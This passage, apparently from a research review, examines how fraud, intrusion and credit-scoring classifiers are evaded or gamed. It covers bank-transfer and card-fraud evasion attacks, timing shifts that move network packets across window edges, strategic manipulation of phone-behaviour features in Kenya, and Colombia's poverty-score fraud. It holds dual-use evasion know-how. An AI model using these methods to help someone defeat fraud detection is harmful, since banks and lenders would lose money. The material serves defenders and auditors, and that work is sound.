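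The active-learning detector combines anomaly scores, analyst feedback and a random forest. It had the lowest single evasion rate, 45%, against the strategy of many small transfers. Banksealer, the system the bank used, already missed 89% of ordinary synthetic frauds with the bank analysts' settings, so an evasion rate of 84% does not show that the attack worked especially well against it.

The evasion rate also makes some attacks look more profitable than they were. Carminati and colleagues average it across victims, so a victim with one transfer counts as much as a victim with twenty. For small transfers against the random forest, the black-box evasion rate was 63%, but the attacker stole only 28% of the amount attempted, about €650,000 of €2.34 million. The detector caught at least one transfer from 93% of the victims. With the largest transfers, the attacker stole 48% of the amount attempted,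 and the detector caught at least one transfer in 68% of cases.

### Why partial knowledge added so little

Attackers who knew the training data or the feature formulas evaded detection about as often as those who didn't, and sometimes less often. Carminati and colleagues report this result without fully explaining it, but the experimental set-up suggests several reasons.

First, extra knowledge gave the thief no new controls, since at every level of knowledge the thief could change only the amount and the time. The black-box attacker also started with the most useful information, the victim's recent transactions, so it could estimate the aggregates. Not knowing the formulas was a limited handicap, because the attacker's own features were also counts, totals and means over similar windows.

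With full knowledge, the oracle and the bank's detector are the same model. Any transfer that passes one passes the other, so the 100% follows from the design. With partial knowledge, the two models disagree about some transfers, and the attacker can't tell which ones.

The white-box attacker, who had full knowledge, also had to be more cautious. Against the random forest, this attacker made only 31–39% of the planned transfers, while the black-box attacker made 50–70%. With the largest transfers, the white-box attacker stole €7.7 million and the black-box attacker €8.1 million. Full knowledge brought in more money with the other two strategies, but its most consistent benefit was that the bank never detected the fraud.

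The small differences between the partial levels don't mean much, because the oracles also differed in size and in how many transfers they let through. The experiment also didn't test an attacker without a bank dataset or the victim's history. Both are hard to get. Carminati and colleagues suggest that an attacker could get the history through malware or phishing, and say that banks guard their data closely.

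### When the card's history is hidden

Lunghi and colleagues designed FRAUD-RLA for a thief who has only the card and never sees the aggregates over its past payments. The thief also has no oracle to practise on, so every test is a real payment that may get the card blocked if it is refused.

The attack uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. For each payment, the program takes the known features as input and draws values for the controllable ones from a probability distribution. It gets a reward of 1 if the payment goes through and 0 if it doesn't, then adjusts the distribution. The program has to balance trying new kinds of payment against repeating those that have worked.

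Lunghi and colleagues tested the attack on simulated card payments, the European card dataset that *Foe for Fraud* used, and artificial clusters of points. They balanced the datasets so that half the records were frauds. The detectors were a random forest and a neural network, each combined with a rule that rejected any payment with a feature value in the most extreme 10%.

The simulated payments have meaningful features, so the researchers could separate the customer's history from the history of the terminal, the device that accepts the card. The table shows the success rate over the first 4,000 payments, with the rate for the best version of mimicry in brackets. Mimicry is a simpler attack that copies the statistics of genuine payments, so it needs a sample of them.

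| Features the thief can set | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Payment, customer history and terminal history | 75% (86%) | 89% (90%) |
| Payment and terminal history | 74% (66%) | 92% (75%) |
| Payment and customer history | 53% (57%) | 91% (60%) |
| Payment only | 28% (26%) | 97% (33%) |

The attacker in the last row is closest to a real card thief. The random forest let through 28% of this attacker's payments, not far above the 18% of ordinary frauds it missed in testing. If each refusal blocked a card, the thief would lose about 2,880 cards in 4,000 attempts. The neural network was just as accurate on ordinary frauds, but it let through 97% of the attacker's payments. The attack's success rate against it already averaged about 80% over the first 300 payments.

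The European dataset contains principal components with no clear meaning, so the researchers chose at random which ones the thief could set. This let them vary the share of controllable features. The ranges below cover different ways of splitting the remaining features into known and unknown.

| Share the thief can set | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 91% (99%) | 93% (94%) |
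| 75% | 90–91% (91–92%) | 94% (58–60%) |
| 50% | 89–90% (65–71%) | 95% (39–41%) |
| 25% | 64–69% (34–35%) | 96% (26–28%) |

Mimicry depended heavily on control over the features. FRAUD-RLA lost little against the random forest until it controlled only a quarter of them. Against the neural network, it did slightly better with less control, which is strange because an attacker can always leave extra options unused. The most likely explanation is that with fewer features to set, it has less to explore while learning and fewer chances to break the rule on extreme values.

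A lender or bank therefore can't estimate its risk from the share of controllable features alone, because that risk also depends on how quickly an attacker can learn to use them.

FRAUD-RLA still falls between a feature-space attack and a problem-space attack. The experiment doesn't recompute the aggregates after the thief chooses an amount. In many real pipelines, a large payment would immediately raise the card's daily total and the distance from its usual amount. These side effects could make the real success rate higher or lower. The first three rows of the simulated-payment table are closer to a feature-space attack, because they let the thief set averages and counts directly.

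### Moving events across the edge of a window

Aggregates depend on the timing of events as well as their contents. If a customer makes payments of 600 at 23:50 and 00:10, a pipeline that totals payments by calendar day records 600 for each day. If both payments arrive before midnight, it records 1,200 for one day. A window that looks back 24 hours from each payment is less sensitive to this timing, because the second payment brings the total to 1,200 in both cases.

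Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (2026), in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, studied the problem in intrusion detection for industrial networks. Their pipeline divides each flow, a series of packets between the same two endpoints, into fixed two-second windows. For each window, it computes the number of packets, total bytes, duration, and the mean and standard deviation of the gaps between packets. The attacker slightly changes the timing of some packets so that they fall in a neighbouring window. The attacker doesn't change the packets' contents and doesn't need to query the detector.

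The researchers changed the timestamps in recorded traffic from two datasets and recomputed all five features. No shift could exceed the flow's normal variation in timing. An average of 8.7% of packets changed windows when shifts were also limited to 0.1 seconds, and 78.4% did when the limit was one second.

At the one-second limit, the share of previously detected windows that escaped detection ranged from zero to 96% across 14 kinds of malicious traffic and three detectors. A flow needed at least three packets to qualify, and the researchers dropped two further kinds of traffic because too few flows did. Above that minimum, the number of packets mattered less than how many windows a flow covered and how close its packets were to a window's edge. The attack worked best on slow traffic that keeps connections occupied. For several other kinds, many packets moved to different windows, but the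 features didn't change enough to affect the decision.

Part of the success came from windows that lost all their packets and so produced no record for the detector to classify. These windows also can't count as errors, which may help explain why accuracy on one kind of slow traffic stayed above 91% while 79–91% of the previously detected windows escaped detection. A test that checks only the records reaching the model would miss these empty windows.

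Ennaji and colleagues also checked whether the features were arithmetically plausible, for example whether a window's duration was consistent with its packet count and the gaps between packets. The check flagged between 2.6% and 47.7% of the altered windows in two kinds of traffic, even though the pipeline had computed the features of every window from a list of packets. Such rules can therefore reject feature vectors that real records produce. However, the researchers did not send the altered traffic over a network, where the other side's replies might also have changed.

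### When the cheaper test is good enough

Realistic attacks can be slow to run. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, measured attacks in three fields and found the realistic ones between 3.8 and 22,650 times slower than the fastest alternative. The largest gap was in malware, where altering one file took 45 seconds and altering one feature vector took 0.002 seconds.

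They then tested whether models could be hardened with low-compute attacks instead of realistic ones. Hardening means training a model on attacked examples so that it learns to classify them correctly. If both kinds of attack expose the same weaknesses, hardening with low-compute attacks should also protect against realistic ones. The table shows accuracy under the realistic attack for one dataset from each field.

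| Field | No hardening | Hardened with cheap attacks | Hardened with the realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 12% | 19% | 43% |
| Botnet traffic | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Malware | 76% | 75–77% | 95% |

For botnet traffic, the attack that took less compute was a full substitute for the more compute-intensive one. It was a weak substitute for text and useless for malware, where using four times as many of its examples made no difference.

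Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing where the attacks moved the examples. For botnets, both attacks pushed the features in almost the same direction and changed the same feature most. For malware, the attacks differed in both direction and distance. The unrealistic edits covered about 2% of the distance to the nearest harmless file, while the realistic ones went about 42 times that distance. A distance limit suited to the unrealistic attack would have excluded all the typical realistic changes.

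Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, cite this work to support using feature-space tests that enforce constraints as a less computationally demanding way to assess models for tabular data. The cited study is rather weak evidence for that. Its "realistic" botnet attack was itself a constrained feature-space attack, though designed so that the results could be turned back into traffic. In the malware experiment, which altered real files, one of the feature-space attacks did obey known constraints, but it still didn't help and was slow, at 36 seconds per example. The study also measured how useful attacks are for training, which is different from how often each attack succeeds.

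Pierazzi and colleagues give a more precise answer. In their theory, a feature-space attack is enough to prove that a real one is possible if the adversary knows how to produce every feature change the constraints allow, without side effects. Stated income nearly meets this condition because the applicant can type a figure that produces almost any value of its logarithm. If only some features meet the condition, a test can edit those and leave the rest unchanged. Means, counts and totals over the same payments don't meet it because they change together.

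The theory also supports the earlier point that a failed feature-space attack is reassuring only if the search covered every vector the adversary could produce. Running an unconstrained attack and then discarding the impossible vectors is no substitute for such a search. Zeng and colleagues point out that this measures how many attempts were infeasible, but not how well an attacker would do by respecting the constraints from the start.

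Carminati and colleagues' bank data show that editing features directly can give very different results from attacking through raw transfers. In a separate experiment, they edited the aggregate features of frauds. The best of three methods fooled a neural network 99% of the time, but only 16% of the altered frauds also fooled a random forest trained on the same data. When the attacker worked through raw transfers, the black-box evasion rates were 87% for a neural network and 62% for a random forest. The comparison is loose because the models and frauds differed, but a bank that relied on direct edits could have overestimated the risk to the neural network and badly underestimated the risk to the random forest.

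The argument that these experiments take too much work is also weaker for banks and lenders than for malware researchers, who have to run each altered file in isolation to see whether it still works. A payment is a row in a table, so a bank can add a hypothetical one to a copy of a customer's history and run its own pipeline on the result, which also captures the payment's side effects on other features.

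## A field experiment that measured what manipulation costs

A bank can add a hypothetical payment to a customer's history and compute its effect on the score, but it can't learn from this whether the customer would make the payment. Her choice depends on what the payment costs her and what approval is worth to her. Researchers study this trade-off under the name strategic classification. In the usual model, described in *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026), a firm picks a rule, and each person then changes their features only if the change turns a refusal into an approval and costs less than the approval is worth. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) describes this as a Stackelberg game, in which one side moves first and the other responds. The firm moves first, so it can choose its rule with people's responses in mind.

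Most of this research assumes values for the costs of manipulation. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) measured those costs by paying people in Kenya to change how they used their phones.

### The response to a rule

Suppose a rule pays a person α + β′*x*. Here *x* is the list of her features, β is the list of weights, α is a fixed amount, and β′*x* means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. Without the rule, she would behave in her natural way, *x*₀. Behaving differently costs her

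½(*x* − *x*₀)′*C*(*x* − *x*₀)

where *C* is the cost matrix. Its diagonal entries set the cost of changing each feature alone, and the other entries say how changing one feature affects the cost of changing another. The costs are quadratic, so doubling a change quadruples its cost. The person keeps going until a further small change would cost as much as it brings in. At that point β = *C*(*x* − *x*₀), which gives

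new behaviour = natural behaviour + *C*⁻¹β

If all off-diagonal entries are zero, each feature changes by its weight divided by its cost. The table shows these changes for a rule that pays 0.6 cents for each text and each call, using two of the costs estimated in Kenya.

| | Texts sent | Calls made |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, in cents per action squared | 0.03 | 0.48 |
| Extra actions | 20 | 1.25 |
| Extra payment, in cents | 12 | 0.75 |
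| Cost of the effort, in cents | 6 | 0.375 |

The rule gives texts and calls equal weight, but the person changes her number of texts 16 times as much as her number of calls. Her effort always costs half of the extra payment, because the first extra text costs almost nothing and the last one costs the full 0.6 cents.

Now suppose texting people makes it easier to call them, and the entry linking the two features is −0.06. The same payments then produce 30 extra texts and 5 extra calls. Even if the rule paid only for texts, she would make about three extra calls. Attackers who manipulate raw records have to deal with this kind of side effect.

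The predicted behaviour depends on the cost formula. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) shows that when costs are linear, people put all their effort into the single feature that raises the score most per unit of cost. They spread their effort over several features when costs are quadratic.

### Paying people to change one habit

Björkegren and colleagues worked with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, to build an app that recorded how people used their phones, much as digital lenders' apps do. They recruited 1,557 adults. The app turned each person's calls, texts, location, battery level and app use into more than 1,000 weekly features. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they instead made weekly payments similar in size to a typical digital loan in Kenya at the time, about $4.80.

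In control weeks, participants got a flat payment whatever they did, so the researchers could estimate their natural behaviour. In other weeks, the app offered a randomly chosen payment for a single behaviour, such as 3 Kenyan shillings (about 3 US cents) for each text sent in the evening. A few offers deducted money instead.

The experiment assigned offers at random, so a difference in behaviour could be attributed to the payment. For example, if 2 cents per text produces 60 extra texts, the cost is 2/60, or about 0.03. Participants saw the offer only after opting in for the week, so it could not affect who opted in, though it might have affected who uploaded their data at the end.

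The quadratic formula implies that doubling a payment doubles the change in behaviour. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) reports that this was roughly true, although people seemed to respond less to deductions than to rewards.

### What the costs say about origin and transformation

The appendix lists estimated costs for 64 features. The table shows ten of them.

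| Feature, over one week | Cost, in cents per unit squared |
|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.03 |
| Texts received | 0.04 |
| Calls made | 0.48 |
| Calls received | 1.11 |
| Texts sent on the busiest day | 1.68 |
| Texts sent on the quietest day | 3.03 |
| Number of people texted | 5.45 |
| Variation in texts sent between weekdays | 28.15 |
| Texts received on the quietest day | 25,618 |
| Average length of a call, in seconds | 3,108,632 |

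Data that other people produce is sometimes, but not always, harder to manipulate. A participant can make a call alone but needs someone else to call her, and the estimated cost of manipulating calls received is more than twice that of calls made. For texts, the two costs are almost equal (0.035 and 0.037 before rounding). One likely reason is that people can get more texts by sending more and receiving replies.

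The cost of manipulating a feature also depended on how it was computed from the raw data. The total, the busiest day and the quietest day all summarise the same texts, yet their costs range from 0.03 to 3.03. Part of this range comes from the units. If moving a feature by one takes *k* actions, its cost per unit squared is *k*² times the cost per action squared. Someone who texts equally often every day needs seven extra texts to raise her quietest day by one, which alone would raise the cost from 0.03 to 1.47, about half the 3.03 measured for the quietest day.

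Units don't explain the high cost estimate for the busiest-day feature, since one extra text on that day raises the feature by one. Packing texts into a single day may be more tiresome than spreading them over a week. But if effort depended only on the number of extra texts per day, the cost would be 7 × 0.03, or 0.21, only an eighth of the estimate.

The busiest and quietest days are easier to compare because both features count texts on a single day. Manipulating the quietest-day count costs 1.8 times as much as manipulating the busiest-day count, which agrees with the earlier calculation that a minimum is harder to raise than a maximum.

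The experiment's cost estimate for the standard deviation is about 90 times higher than the calculated cost. By the earlier formula, someone who texts equally often on five weekdays can raise the standard deviation by one with 2.5 extra texts on one day. Since weekday texts have a cost of 0.05, the standard deviation should cost about 0.3, but the estimate is 28.15. The offer described the feature in everyday words, as texts varying "a lot" between weekdays, and participants may not have worked out how to increase it. Someone who knows the formula could probably do so at much lower cost, so this complicated feature may owe much of its protection to people not understanding it.

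The largest cost estimates mean that the payment produced almost no measurable response, and they are not realistic prices. Taken literally, at 3,108,632 cents per second squared, lengthening one's average call by one second would cost about $15,500, though anyone can talk for longer. The estimation method also pulled uncertain estimates towards infinite cost.

The smaller figures are also imprecise. In a separate regression, each cent offered per text raised the number of texts sent by 24.5, with a standard error of 16.1, so the data are compatible with no response. Taken together, however, the responses to the payments were statistically significant (*p* < 0.001). The estimates are therefore better for separating features that are very cheap to manipulate from very expensive ones than for ranking features with similar costs.

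The experiment also left out declared data such as stated income, where the main deterrent to manipulation is the risk of being caught lying. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites an example from Indonesia. After a census added a question about flat-screen televisions, people in a follow-up survey underreported owning one by 16%, apparently to look poorer.

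### A rule that allows for manipulation

Manipulation makes predictions less accurate because people differ in how much they do it. If everyone sent 20 extra texts, a lender could subtract 20 from each total and predict just as well. Björkegren and colleagues estimate that a person at the 90th percentile of manipulation ability finds it twice as easy to change a behaviour as a person at the 10th. People who reported advanced technical skills found it 9% easier on average, but observable traits like this did not explain most of the variation.

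An ordinary rule chooses its weights to fit natural behaviour. The manipulation-aware rule instead minimises the expected value of

(*y* − α − β′(*x*₀ + *C*⁻¹β))²

where *y* is the payment the person should get. The weights β appear twice because they determine both how people change their behaviour and how much each change counts.

An invented example shows the effect. Suppose two unrelated features, each with a variance of 1, predict *y* equally well, so that *y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂. Let *v* be the variance between people in how easily they can change a feature, where ease is 1 divided by cost. If these differences have nothing to do with *y* and the lender corrects for the average change, each feature adds this much to the mean squared error:

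(1 − β)² + *v*β⁴

The first term is the information lost by giving the feature too little weight, and the second term is the noise from people manipulating it to different degrees. Halving the weight removes 15/16 of that noise. If the second feature costs ten times as much to change as the first, *v* is 4 for the first feature and 0.04 for the second.

| Rule | Weight on the cheap feature | Weight on the expensive feature | Error if nobody responds | Error if people respond |
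|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 4.04 |
| Manipulation-aware | 0.42 | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

The manipulation-aware rule keeps the feature that is easy to manipulate because it is still informative. The rule is less accurate than the ordinary one when nobody manipulates, but far more accurate when people do.

The next table shows the rules that Björkegren and colleagues used to identify people with high incomes. The ordinary rule came from LASSO, a form of linear regression that drops weak features. The last two columns give the response formula's results for each rule.

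| Feature | Ordinary weight, in cents | Manipulation-aware weight, in cents | Predicted change, ordinary | Predicted change, manipulation-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | −0.395 | −0.107 | −11.3 | −3.1 |
| Texts received | +0.065 | 0 | +1.8 | 0 |
| Evening texts, sent or received | 0 | −0.121 | 0 | −2.1 |
| Calls made | +0.625 | +0.542 | +1.3 | +1.1 |

The new rule keeps most of the weight on calls but removes much of the weight on texts. It splits its penalty on texts between two overlapping features. An evening text that someone sends counts towards both, so sending one fewer lowers both. But the model treats the two reductions as separate efforts, because Björkegren and colleagues could not estimate the off-diagonal costs precisely and set them all to zero.

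### Accuracy when the rule is hidden or disclosed

In the last eight weeks, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed that they had a certain characteristic, such as a high income. The researchers used eight characteristics, including intelligence, marital status and technical skill. They randomly assigned people to an ordinary or a manipulation-aware rule, and either hid the rule or disclosed it. With disclosure, participants saw the formula and could move sliders to see how much different behaviour would earn. Each rule used at most three features.

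People who had to guess the rule often guessed wrong. Only 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction the rule rewarded when it was hidden, compared with 75.4% when it was disclosed, though most of the individual estimates were too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

The next table gives the typical error across all eight characteristics, measured as the root mean squared difference between what the rule paid people and what it should have paid them.

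| Rule | Hidden | Disclosed | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $3.78 | $4.64 | 23% |
| Manipulation-aware | $3.71 | $4.13 | 11% |

When the rules were disclosed, the manipulation-aware rule's error was 11% lower than the ordinary rule's (*p* = 0.021). For income alone, the gap was $0.19 and could easily be due to chance. Björkegren and colleagues calculate the 9.3% loss from disclosing the manipulation-aware rule by comparing it with the hidden ordinary rule. That comparison suits a lender that now keeps an ordinary rule secret and is considering switching to a disclosed, manipulation-aware one.

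Older figures appear under other titles. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* reported losses of 23% for the ordinary rule and about 8% for the manipulation-aware one. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023), in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, reported 17% and 6%. A Columbia University project page, CDEP's *Manipulation-Proof Prediction* (2023), used another title. The current title uses "robust" instead of "proof", which suits the results better.

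A check in the 2026 appendix casts some doubt on the 23% figure. The check leaves out participants whom the researchers had earlier paid to change a behaviour used in the rule. With disclosure, the manipulation-aware rule still has a lower error than the ordinary rule, at $4.11 against $4.68. But the ordinary rule's error was higher when the rule was hidden, at $5.12, than when it was disclosed. The hidden figure has a standard error of $0.45, so this difference may be noise. Even so, the evidence that the manipulation-aware rule does better under disclosure is firmer than the evidence on how much disclosure harms an ordinary rule.

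The choice of characteristics probably favoured the new method. One criterion was that the two methods should produce clearly different rules, and according to the appendix, this tends to select cases sensitive to manipulation.

The model also overestimated the error of the disclosed ordinary rules, predicting $7.78 when the actual error was $4.64. For the manipulation-aware rules, it predicted $4.02, close to the actual $4.13. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that the method works by avoiding weights that encourage manipulation, even though it doesn't predict the amount of manipulation exactly.

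### Can a survey replace the experiment?

Few lenders would spend months paying customers to change their habits, so Björkegren and colleagues asked 13 experts and 158 online workers to predict how Kenyan phone owners would respond to the payments. A typical question was how many texts people who usually send 55 a week would send if they were paid 2 cents for each.

The correlation between the survey costs and the measured costs was only 0.30. For seven features used in the income and intelligence rules, the measured costs differed by a factor of about 100, while the survey costs ranged only from 3.8 to 5.9. The survey calculation may have caused some of this mismatch. It divides the payment by each respondent's predicted change, treats any change below 0.001 as 0.001, and averages the results. A respondent who expects no change therefore counts 20,000 times as much as one who expects 20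 extra texts, so the average may mainly reflect how many people expected no change, and a median might have worked better.

Even these poor estimates were useful in one of two simulations. The table gives the error the model predicts for disclosed rules. Its figures differ slightly from the earlier ones because the researchers re-estimated the rules after the experiment.

| Rule | Income | Intelligence |
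|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $3.876 | $4.988 |
| Manipulation-aware, survey costs | $3.644 | $4.989 |
| Manipulation-aware, measured costs | $3.591 | $4.975 |
| Ordinary, using only the half of features with the highest costs | $3.602 | $4.991 |

For income, using the survey costs gave about 80% of the improvement that the measured costs gave. For intelligence, it gave none, though there was hardly anything to gain. Excluding the half of the features that were easiest to manipulate worked almost as well for income, but it requires knowing which features those are. *Strategic Feature Selection* (2026) recommends choosing features by both manipulability and predictive power, because dropping every manipulable feature may also discard useful information.

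In their appendix, Björkegren and colleagues suggest that precise cost estimates may not be essential. However, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023) prove in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* that for a broad class of cost functions, even a small error in the estimated cost can, in the worst case, make a classifier no more accurate than a trivial one.

The two findings are compatible. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld consider the worst case for rules that sort people into classes, where a small error in the estimated cost of manipulation can let a whole group cross the threshold. In Kenya, the payment rose gradually with each action, so a small error in the estimated costs caused only a small error in the payments. A lender's decision to approve or refuse a loan is closer to the case Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld consider.

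### When manipulation carries information or does some good

In the cases so far, manipulation has only added noise. But if the people a lender wants to approve also find it easier to change their features, the change can help the lender identify them. Suppose a lender gives extra points to applicants who upload a year of receipts. Many will do it only for the points. If organised people find this easier and also repay more reliably, the receipts still help predict repayment.

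The appendix simulates both possibilities with a feature that is easy to manipulate and one that is almost impossible to change. The table shows the mean squared error.

| Who finds manipulation easier | Ordinary rule, nobody responds | Ordinary rule, people respond | Manipulation-aware rule, people respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with high *y* | 24.6 | 20.5 | 10.4 |
| People with low *y* | 24.6 | 80.1 | 29.5 |

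When people with high *y* found manipulation easier, manipulation made even the ordinary rule more accurate. In that case, the manipulation-aware rule gave the easily manipulated feature a weight of 1.88, close to the ordinary rule's 1.96. In the other case, it cut the weight to 0.31. To choose the right weight, a lender has to know how manipulation ability relates to repayment among its own applicants. The simulation assumed that the rule's designer knew during training how hard manipulation was for each person.

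Changing a feature can also improve the outcome. *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* gives the example of an exam that makes students study and learn. The same can happen in lending. Björkegren and colleagues cite a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which people named getting larger digital loans among their top five reasons for saving in mobile money accounts. The lender gains from this incentive if the savings help people repay, but not if they withdraw the money as soon as the loan arrives.

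The Kenyan model leaves out this possibility, which is reasonable for the rules it covers, since sending fewer texts doesn't make anyone richer. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* studies rules that people can respond to by actually improving. Learning the best such rule requires outcomes that people produce only after the rule is in use, because their efforts depend on it. A lender therefore can't tell from old loans alone whether rewarding savings would make people more likely to repay or only raise their account balances.

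### Small payments, weak predictions and organised fraud

The phone data predicted people's characteristics poorly. Regressions on ten features explained about 3% of the variation in income and intelligence, which Björkegren and colleagues attribute to observing a small, fairly uniform group for a short time. For intelligence, the right payment was either $0 or $10, so paying everyone $5 would have given an error of exactly $5, and the ordinary rule's error was $4.97 on natural behaviour. A lender with more informative features has more accuracy to lose, and the percentages from Kenya don't show how much it would lose to manipulation.

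The stakes were also low, as disclosed rules paid an average of less than $4 a week, and the response formula cannot simply be scaled up. Under the ordinary income rule, the formula predicts about 11 fewer texts a week. At five times the stakes, it would predict 56 fewer, which is more than the 55 a typical person sent in total, according to the survey.

Participants also faced simpler rules than most borrowers do. Each disclosed formula had at most three features, and over most of its range every extra action earned the same amount. Real credit models may combine hundreds of features in decision trees and then apply a threshold. The closed formula for the best response does not hold for such models, and *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers* (2025) treats finding that response as a separate computational problem.

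Ordinary people may not find that response even when they get an explanation. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (2024) reports a user study in which most participants responded suboptimally after learning how important each feature was. The costs measured in Kenya include the effect of such mistakes because the measurements are based on what people actually did. A lender that used those figures against professional fraudsters would overestimate its protection.

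The experiment did not include organised fraud, and each participant had one phone, one account and a week to respond to each offer. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 Bloomberg report of a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's approvals for several months, then took $30,000 in one day and disappeared. He could spread the effort of learning the rule over all his accounts, and the cost matrix has no entry for effort reused in this way.

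A classifier can also change the cost of manipulating it. *Learning Classifiers That Induce Markets* (2025) studies what happens when people can buy the features that a classifier rewards. Demand creates a market for those features, and the cost of manipulation becomes a price that depends on the classifier and on how many other people are buying. Piggybacking, in which companies charge a fee to add people to strangers' credit card accounts, already works this way.

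## What the distributions of features and predictions reveal in deployed systems

A lender can look for manipulation without running an experiment like the one in Kenya, because it already keeps records of the applications it has scored. Distribution analysis examines how often each value of a feature, score or decision occurs in these records, and how that changes. A lender can use it before an attack to find the values that would be worth faking, and after an attack to look for traces of faked values.

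### Looking for weak points before an attack

An auditor can plot how common each value of a controllable feature is and, on the same chart, how that value affects the score. The usual measure of the effect is partial dependence. To calculate it for a value *v*, the auditor takes *n* past applicants, sets the feature to *v* for all of them, leaves their other features unchanged, and averages the scores:

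PD(*v*) = (1/*n*) Σ *f*(*v*, other features of applicant *i*)

Repeating this for many values gives a curve. Almeida recommends such curves because attackers find out by trial and error which values of a feature change the score, especially in tree models and neural networks, where the relationship between the feature and the score can be irregular.

The next table applies the method to stated income at the app lender, with invented figures for 10,000 past applicants.

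| Stated monthly income | Past applicants | Average score if everyone stated a typical income from this band |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30,000 | 2,600 | 0.71 |
| 30,000 to 49,999 | 3,900 | 0.74 |
| 50,000 to 74,999 | 2,300 | 0.76 |
| 75,000 to 99,999 | 1,000 | 0.83 |
| 100,000 to 299,999 | 188 | 0.84 |
| 300,000 or more | 12 | 0.90 |

The steep step at 75,000 is the most obvious problem. Our applicant stated 60,000 and scored 0.77. If the step affects her as much as it does the average applicant, stating 75,000 would raise her score to 0.84, above the threshold of 0.80.

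The most favourable income band is based on very little data. All 12 applicants in it may have repaid, but a group that size would have a 28% chance of containing no defaults even if the true default rate were 10%. Few honest applicants have an income in this band, but any applicant can enter one.

The auditor should also look for spikes. If, for example, 1,200 of the 3,900 people in the second band have an income of exactly 45,000 because the pipeline fills blanks with that figure, the auditor needs to count them separately from people who typed 45,000.

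The damage the step at 75,000 could do depends on how many scores lie just below the threshold. If 600 of the 2,300 people in the third band score at least 0.73 but less than 0.80, a gain of 0.07 would get all 600 approved. If only 50 people score in that range, the step would do much less damage.

Because partial dependence is an average, it can hide a weakness. If a higher value raises the score by 0.10 for half of the applicants and lowers it by 0.10 for the other half, the curve is flat, but the first half can still gain by reporting a falsely high value. Almeida also suggests SHAP, which divides each prediction among the features. A lender can also rescore individual applicants with one answer changed.

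Partial dependence also shares a weakness with feature-space attacks, because it changes one feature and holds the others fixed. The auditor may therefore average scores for unlikely combinations, such as a stated income of 300,000 with monthly deposits of 5,000. For aggregate features, running hypothetical payments through the whole pipeline gives a more realistic curve.

### A jump at the threshold

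When people know the threshold and can aim for it, their scores tend to bunch just on the favourable side. Suppose the lender counts scores in bins 0.01 wide around the threshold of 0.80 and expects about 100 people in each. The five bins below the threshold now hold 60 people each, and the five above hold 140 each. The lower bins are 200 people short (5 × 40) and the upper bins have 200 too many, so about 200 people appear to have moved across.

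A density test checks whether such a jump could be due to chance. It estimates the height of the distribution just below and just above the threshold, using only the scores on each side, and compares the two. Without manipulation, the heights should be nearly equal, because applicants' circumstances don't change abruptly at 0.80. In this example, a rough version compares the 300 people below with the 700 above. The natural logarithm of 700/300 is 0.85, with a standard error of √(1/300 + 1/700), or 0.07, so the jump is about 12 standard errors. Proper density tests also fit a slope on each side, so that a steadily rising distribution isn't counted as a jump.

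### Colombia's poverty score

One of the clearest recorded jumps involves a simple formula rather than a machine-learning model. From 1994 to 2003, Colombia's Census of the Poor scored families from 0 (poorest) to 100 based on their answers about housing, utilities, education and household members. Urban families who scored 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the software, but municipalities conducted the interviews and processed the answers.

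*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) analysed the records of about 18 million urban residents. In the early years, the distribution of scores was smooth at 47, but interviews peaked before mayoral elections, when many people believed that an interview alone made them eligible. Some time after July 1997, the government explained the formula to local officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, the distribution dropped sharply just above 47, and the drop grew over the following years.

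To find out where the manipulation happened, Camacho and Conover recomputed the scores from the recorded answers. Most matched the scores on file, and the recomputed scores also showed the jump at 47. In most municipalities, therefore, the false data must have entered through the answers, not through someone overwriting the final score. The exceptions included four municipalities with whole-number scores that the formula could not have produced.

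They also looked for families in the same municipality and month whose results matched on all four parts of the score. Where such matches were unusually common, they flagged the people involved, about 415,000. Of these, 97% scored below 47, compared with 50% of respondents in a national survey from 1993. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people in a single day. They came from different neighbourhoods, but all had a score of 31 and identical answers on schooling, earnings and possessions. A density test at 47 would have missed this group because its scores are far below the threshold.

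The researchers checked several innocent explanations for the jump. The formula did not create it, since the scores from the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers are distributed smoothly at 47. A recession in 1999 made people poorer, but the researchers found no jump when they applied the formula to household surveys from 1997 and 2003. They also found no sign that interviewers had shifted towards poorer municipalities or neighbourhoods in a way that would explain the jump.

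The timing of the jump suggests that politicians were involved. The jump was larger where the previous mayoral race had been closer, but only in the six months before mayoral elections. If local officials changed the answers, the families did not have to do anything. A feature's origin therefore has to include whoever enters the data, which for some lenders would be a sales agent paid by commission.

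Camacho and Conover estimate that about three million people had their scores changed, at a cost of about 7% of the health and social security budget. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. They had to assume what the score distribution would have looked like without manipulation, since nobody observed it.

### Appeals that produce a jump

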